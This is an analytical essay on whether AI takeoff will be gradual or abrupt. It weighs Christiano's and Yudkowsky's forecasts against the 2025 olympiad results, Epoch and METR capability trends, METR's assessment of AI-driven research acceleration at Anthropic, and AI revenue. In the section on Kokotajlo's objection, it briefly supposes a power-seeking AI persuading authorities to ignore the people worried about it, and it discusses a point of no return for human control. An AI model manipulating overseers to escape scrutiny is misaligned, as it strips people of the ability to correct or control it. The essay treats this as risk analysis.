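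A bet on them would also be hard to collect. Christiano offered to concede if output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. He admitted this was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky was unlikely to win until the world was about to end. Yudkowsky listed some events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including a four-year doubling of output, 10 trillion dollars spent on training one model, and many programmers earning 10 million dollars a year. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but didn't expect the other two.

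Christiano favoured the gradual view, but he gave about 30 per cent to a fast takeoff by his own doubling test and 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagines. One surprising result could therefore shift his probabilities without refuting his view.

### The olympiad bet

They did find one near-term disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition in which school students attempt six very hard problems. About 8 per cent of contestants win gold. The question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the competition could win gold under its time limits. The original challenge also required developers to publish the AI, but both men dropped that condition.

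Christiano at first put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1 per cent. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8 per cent for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and 4 per cent for one solving the hardest problem in any year's contest by then. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more. Under the scoring Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because he had thought it twice as likely. If none did, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because 92 per cent is only about 1.1 times 84 per cent.

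Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. Olympiad coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI had reported the same score for its own model two days earlier, and Willison (2025) noted that both models failed only on problem 6. An online prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome. Christiano's 4 per cent forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem did better, since his rule usually counts problem 6 as the hardest.

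Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his chance of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, which roughly doubles the odds. He had said that because few people had invested in automated theorem proving, a sudden success there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was also hardly any past trend to extrapolate.

The result is therefore a poor test of the two comparisons, though it does count against Christiano's judgment of how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Yudkowsky based his 16 per cent on the thought that existing methods might be missing a key trick, as Go programs were before AlphaGo, and not on human evolution. One commenter believed that most people working on neural networks would have given a higher probability, and many of them presumably expected gradual progress.

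The International Mathematical Olympiad results from 2024 and 2025 are also open to both readings. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computing took two to three days. A year later, a model read the problems in ordinary English and wrote its proofs in 4.5 hours. It solved one more problem than the 2024 systems had, using a different method. Someone who tracked only the medals would see steady progress, while Yudkowsky could point to a new approach that overtook the old one within a year.

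### A steeper line since 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. The speedup roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

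The trend steepened rather than jumped. The old pace would have given a rise of 16 points in the two years from April 2024, while the new pace gives 30. The extra 14 points equal 21 months of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, so it would not have counted this gain even if it had all arrived in a day.

In 2021, a critic of Christiano predicted that new ideas in AI would have roughly this effect. The critic argued that the first version of a new idea usually needs so much work that it hardly beats the old technology, so the idea changes the rate of progress more than the level. Extrapolating the earlier trend past that point would then fail. Christiano answered that this was broadly compatible with his view. If both sides accept bends, we can't use a bend to decide which of them is right.

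The shape of the curve is a little more informative. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted data it had not used. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and across those three, a pair of separate straight lines predicted best. A feedback loop between AI and AI research would be expected to produce a smoothly accelerating curve, so this result looks more like a change of method. In data running into 2026, Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for the older kind of model.

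Any such line depends on how the scale works. *General capability*, an online essay, compares Epoch's index to IQ. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is as many points as the step from 115 to 130 only because the designers built the scale that way. Developers also choose which abilities to train with tests in mind. A straight line on the index is therefore good evidence that the next score will fall on the line, but weak evidence that AI's real-world abilities are improving evenly.

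METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids part of this problem by measuring in hours. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it from over a hundred software tasks. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models (METR 2026). The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

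The trend turned out much steeper, though. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is a little more than double the pace on a logarithmic scale, whereas Epoch AI had estimated that METR's horizons had accelerated by only 40 per cent. The commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of companies' computing, because a company can easily raise that share tenfold from 1 per cent but not from 50 per cent.

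METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its current tasks, so an abrupt gain beyond that point, where Yudkowsky would expect one, could go unmeasured. A one-hour horizon that grows tenfold a year would pass 16 hours in about 14 months.

### The pace of research inside one company

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about what happens when AI begins to speed up AI research. Christiano expects a long period in which AI's help grows from a little to a great deal. Human evolution had no such period, because hominids couldn't redesign their own brains.

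The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

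If the old pace is 1 and the new one 2, AI contributes about 0.8. This is close to the fourth year of Christiano's 2021 sketch, in which AI's contribution doubles every year. His numbers were only an illustration, and one measurement can't show that the contribution will double next. But AI's contribution did pass through a range in which it was substantial and people still led the work. METR's interviews suggested that AI was mostly assisting researchers, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

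The figure of 2 depends a good deal on which models METR counts. Its main estimate, 1.9, comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were misleadingly low, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest.

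The table puts the measurements on one scale. The last column shows how many years of progress at the old pace equal one year at the new pace.

| Measure | Old pace | New pace | Old-pace years gained in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best score at any time | about 8 points a year until April 2024 | about 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizon, as read in *METR Time Horizons* | about threefold a year before 2024 | about tenfold a year | 2.1 |
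| Anthropic's index, its own models | the pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | 1.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | the pace before October 2025 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.4 |

The first two rows describe a speed-up in 2024, and the last two describe a later one. If Epoch's and Anthropic's indexes are comparable, Anthropic's models are now improving roughly three and a half times as fast as the best models were before April 2024.

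Much of the second speed-up is visible only from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had argued against Pope, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at public models could see one step up, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged pace. He thinks that reading is untenable once the unreleased models are included. This matters for the definition of a continuous takeoff, because the same progress could be continuous for a company's staff and discontinuous for everyone else.

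Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. In the same reply, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

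METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about the stages before full automation. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report gave too little support for its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

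Mowshowitz takes METR's assessment as evidence that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So even without a sudden jump, progress can be faster than a well-informed forecast. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident of this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

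In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a far higher figure than METR's. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but even if they are accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged. A project that took 100 days would now take about 50, with 45 days for the unchanged work and under 5 for the work AI speeds up. Further improvement on the same 55 per cent would save less than 5 more days, so larger gains would require AI to speed up the remaining work.

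### Revenue and world output

Christiano's forecast is mainly about money, so AI revenue should test it better than exam scores do. In about 2023, a defender of the gradual view estimated how strong that test could be. The estimate assumed that an abrupt takeoff could begin when general AI systems earn anywhere from 10 million to 10 trillion dollars a year, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. If revenue passes 1 billion dollars without an abrupt takeoff, that rules out two of the six steps, or a third of the abrupt view's probability, and the odds shift toward the gradual view by a factor of 1.5. At 100 billion dollars the factor would be 3.

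By February 2026, Claude Code alone was earning 2.5 billion dollars a year, which covers 40 per cent of the range and gives a factor of about 1.7. Including other products and companies raises the factor.

A critic who expected an abrupt takeoff objected to starting the range at 10 million dollars. Translation is a business worth some 60 billion dollars a year, and crude translation programs were already useful in the 1990s, so anyone could have predicted that AI would earn at least a billion dollars before it became dangerous. If the range starts at 1 billion, the 2.5 billion from one product gives a factor of only 1.1. The critic also thought that a theory of abrupt takeoff need not predict the revenue of earlier software, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast a radioactive substance decays.

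The first writer accepted part of this but replied that if ordinary AI transforms the economy before general AI arrives, the takeoff was gradual, whatever comes next. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff therefore has to believe that earlier AI will earn less than some limit, say 10 trillion dollars a year, and should be able to explain why it could earn 1 trillion but not 10. This is a good reply, and it means that most of the evidence from revenue is still to come, since the two views differ about revenues far larger than any AI product has earned.

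World output has provided even less evidence so far. It has not doubled in four years, and AI's effect on it is hard to detect. Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Narayanan and Kapoor would all have predicted this for the present stage, so it doesn't favour any of them. But it does limit how the forecasts can be combined. One participant in a recent online discussion pointed out that the world is clearly not yet as transformed as Christiano expected it to be before very powerful AI. If very powerful AI arrives within a year or two, as Mowshowitz thinks possible, the takeoff will probably count as fast by Christiano's test, even if every measure of research progress rose smoothly. The gradual view could then be right about AI's abilities but wrong about its economic effects.

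### Kokotajlo's objection to output

Kokotajlo thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Output rises only after companies have designed new products, built factories and displaced old competitors, so it lags behind the AI abilities that cause the rise. The point of no return depends on different abilities and could come sooner after AI gains them.

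He gives several ways this could happen. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could advise a political faction, but automating most jobs requires AI that is cheaper than people. Governments in a cold war might hoard their best systems instead of selling them. An AI seeking power would not need an army if it could persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who worried about it. Some economic history supports him, as new general technologies such as electric motors may hold back output at first while firms pay to reorganise around them. He also thinks the reverse is possible, with the point of no return coming years after growth takes off.

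His historical example is the European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others would have found this very hard to reverse. But on the figures he used, world output was still close to its long-run trend, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

Christiano answered that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700, and the world's population growth rate roughly doubled between the same periods. Kokotajlo agreed that the example was weaker than he had thought. He was less persuaded by Christiano's other argument, that companies will be able to put AI to work within months, before much better versions exist.

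Output since 2021 can't settle this dispute, because Kokotajlo's scenarios all begin with output on trend. His objection is strongest against people who take flat output as a sign that they have plenty of time. It is weaker against Christiano's narrower claim that growth will speed up first, which could still turn out right or wrong.

### Useful systems and a later threshold

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have most of our brain's design but almost none of our engineering, and have not built spaceships that get 10 per cent of the way to the Moon. A forecaster who thought AI would closely repeat this pattern would have expected systems just short of general intelligence to be nearly worthless.

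AI models that can't run a research project alone can still write code that companies pay for, solve olympiad problems and speed up their developers' work. Christiano predicted flawed but valuable systems like these. They are evidence against any version of the comparison with chimpanzees and humans in which AI isn't useful until the last missing component is found.

Yudkowsky had already allowed for some of this when he described GPT-3 as broad but shallow, and he thought that deeper general ability might still be undiscovered. Because language models start with human culture, their usefulness may also come more from what people have written than from how close the models are to general intelligence. On this reasoning, useful systems were likely even if there is a threshold, so they are only weak evidence against one.

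The arithmetic of the 12-fold and twofold speed-ups shows how a threshold could still lie ahead. If AI does a share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes 2 times faster when the share is 50 per cent, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent. If AI takes over the remaining tasks one at a time, progress becomes extremely fast, but anyone who tracks the share can see it coming. If the remaining 45 per cent all depends on one missing ability, such as judging which new ideas are worth pursuing, which Byrnes calls discernment, the speed-up would stay close to 2 until AI acquired that ability. After that, only computing power and the time that experiments take would limit progress.

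Until then, the two cases could look the same on Epoch's index, METR's horizons and sales figures. Christiano would expect developers to build a weak version of the missing ability first, because even poor judgment would be worth paying for. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Researchers could try to distinguish the two cases by recording which tasks people still do at AI companies, and whether those tasks are disappearing one by one or staying the same while the other work speeds up.
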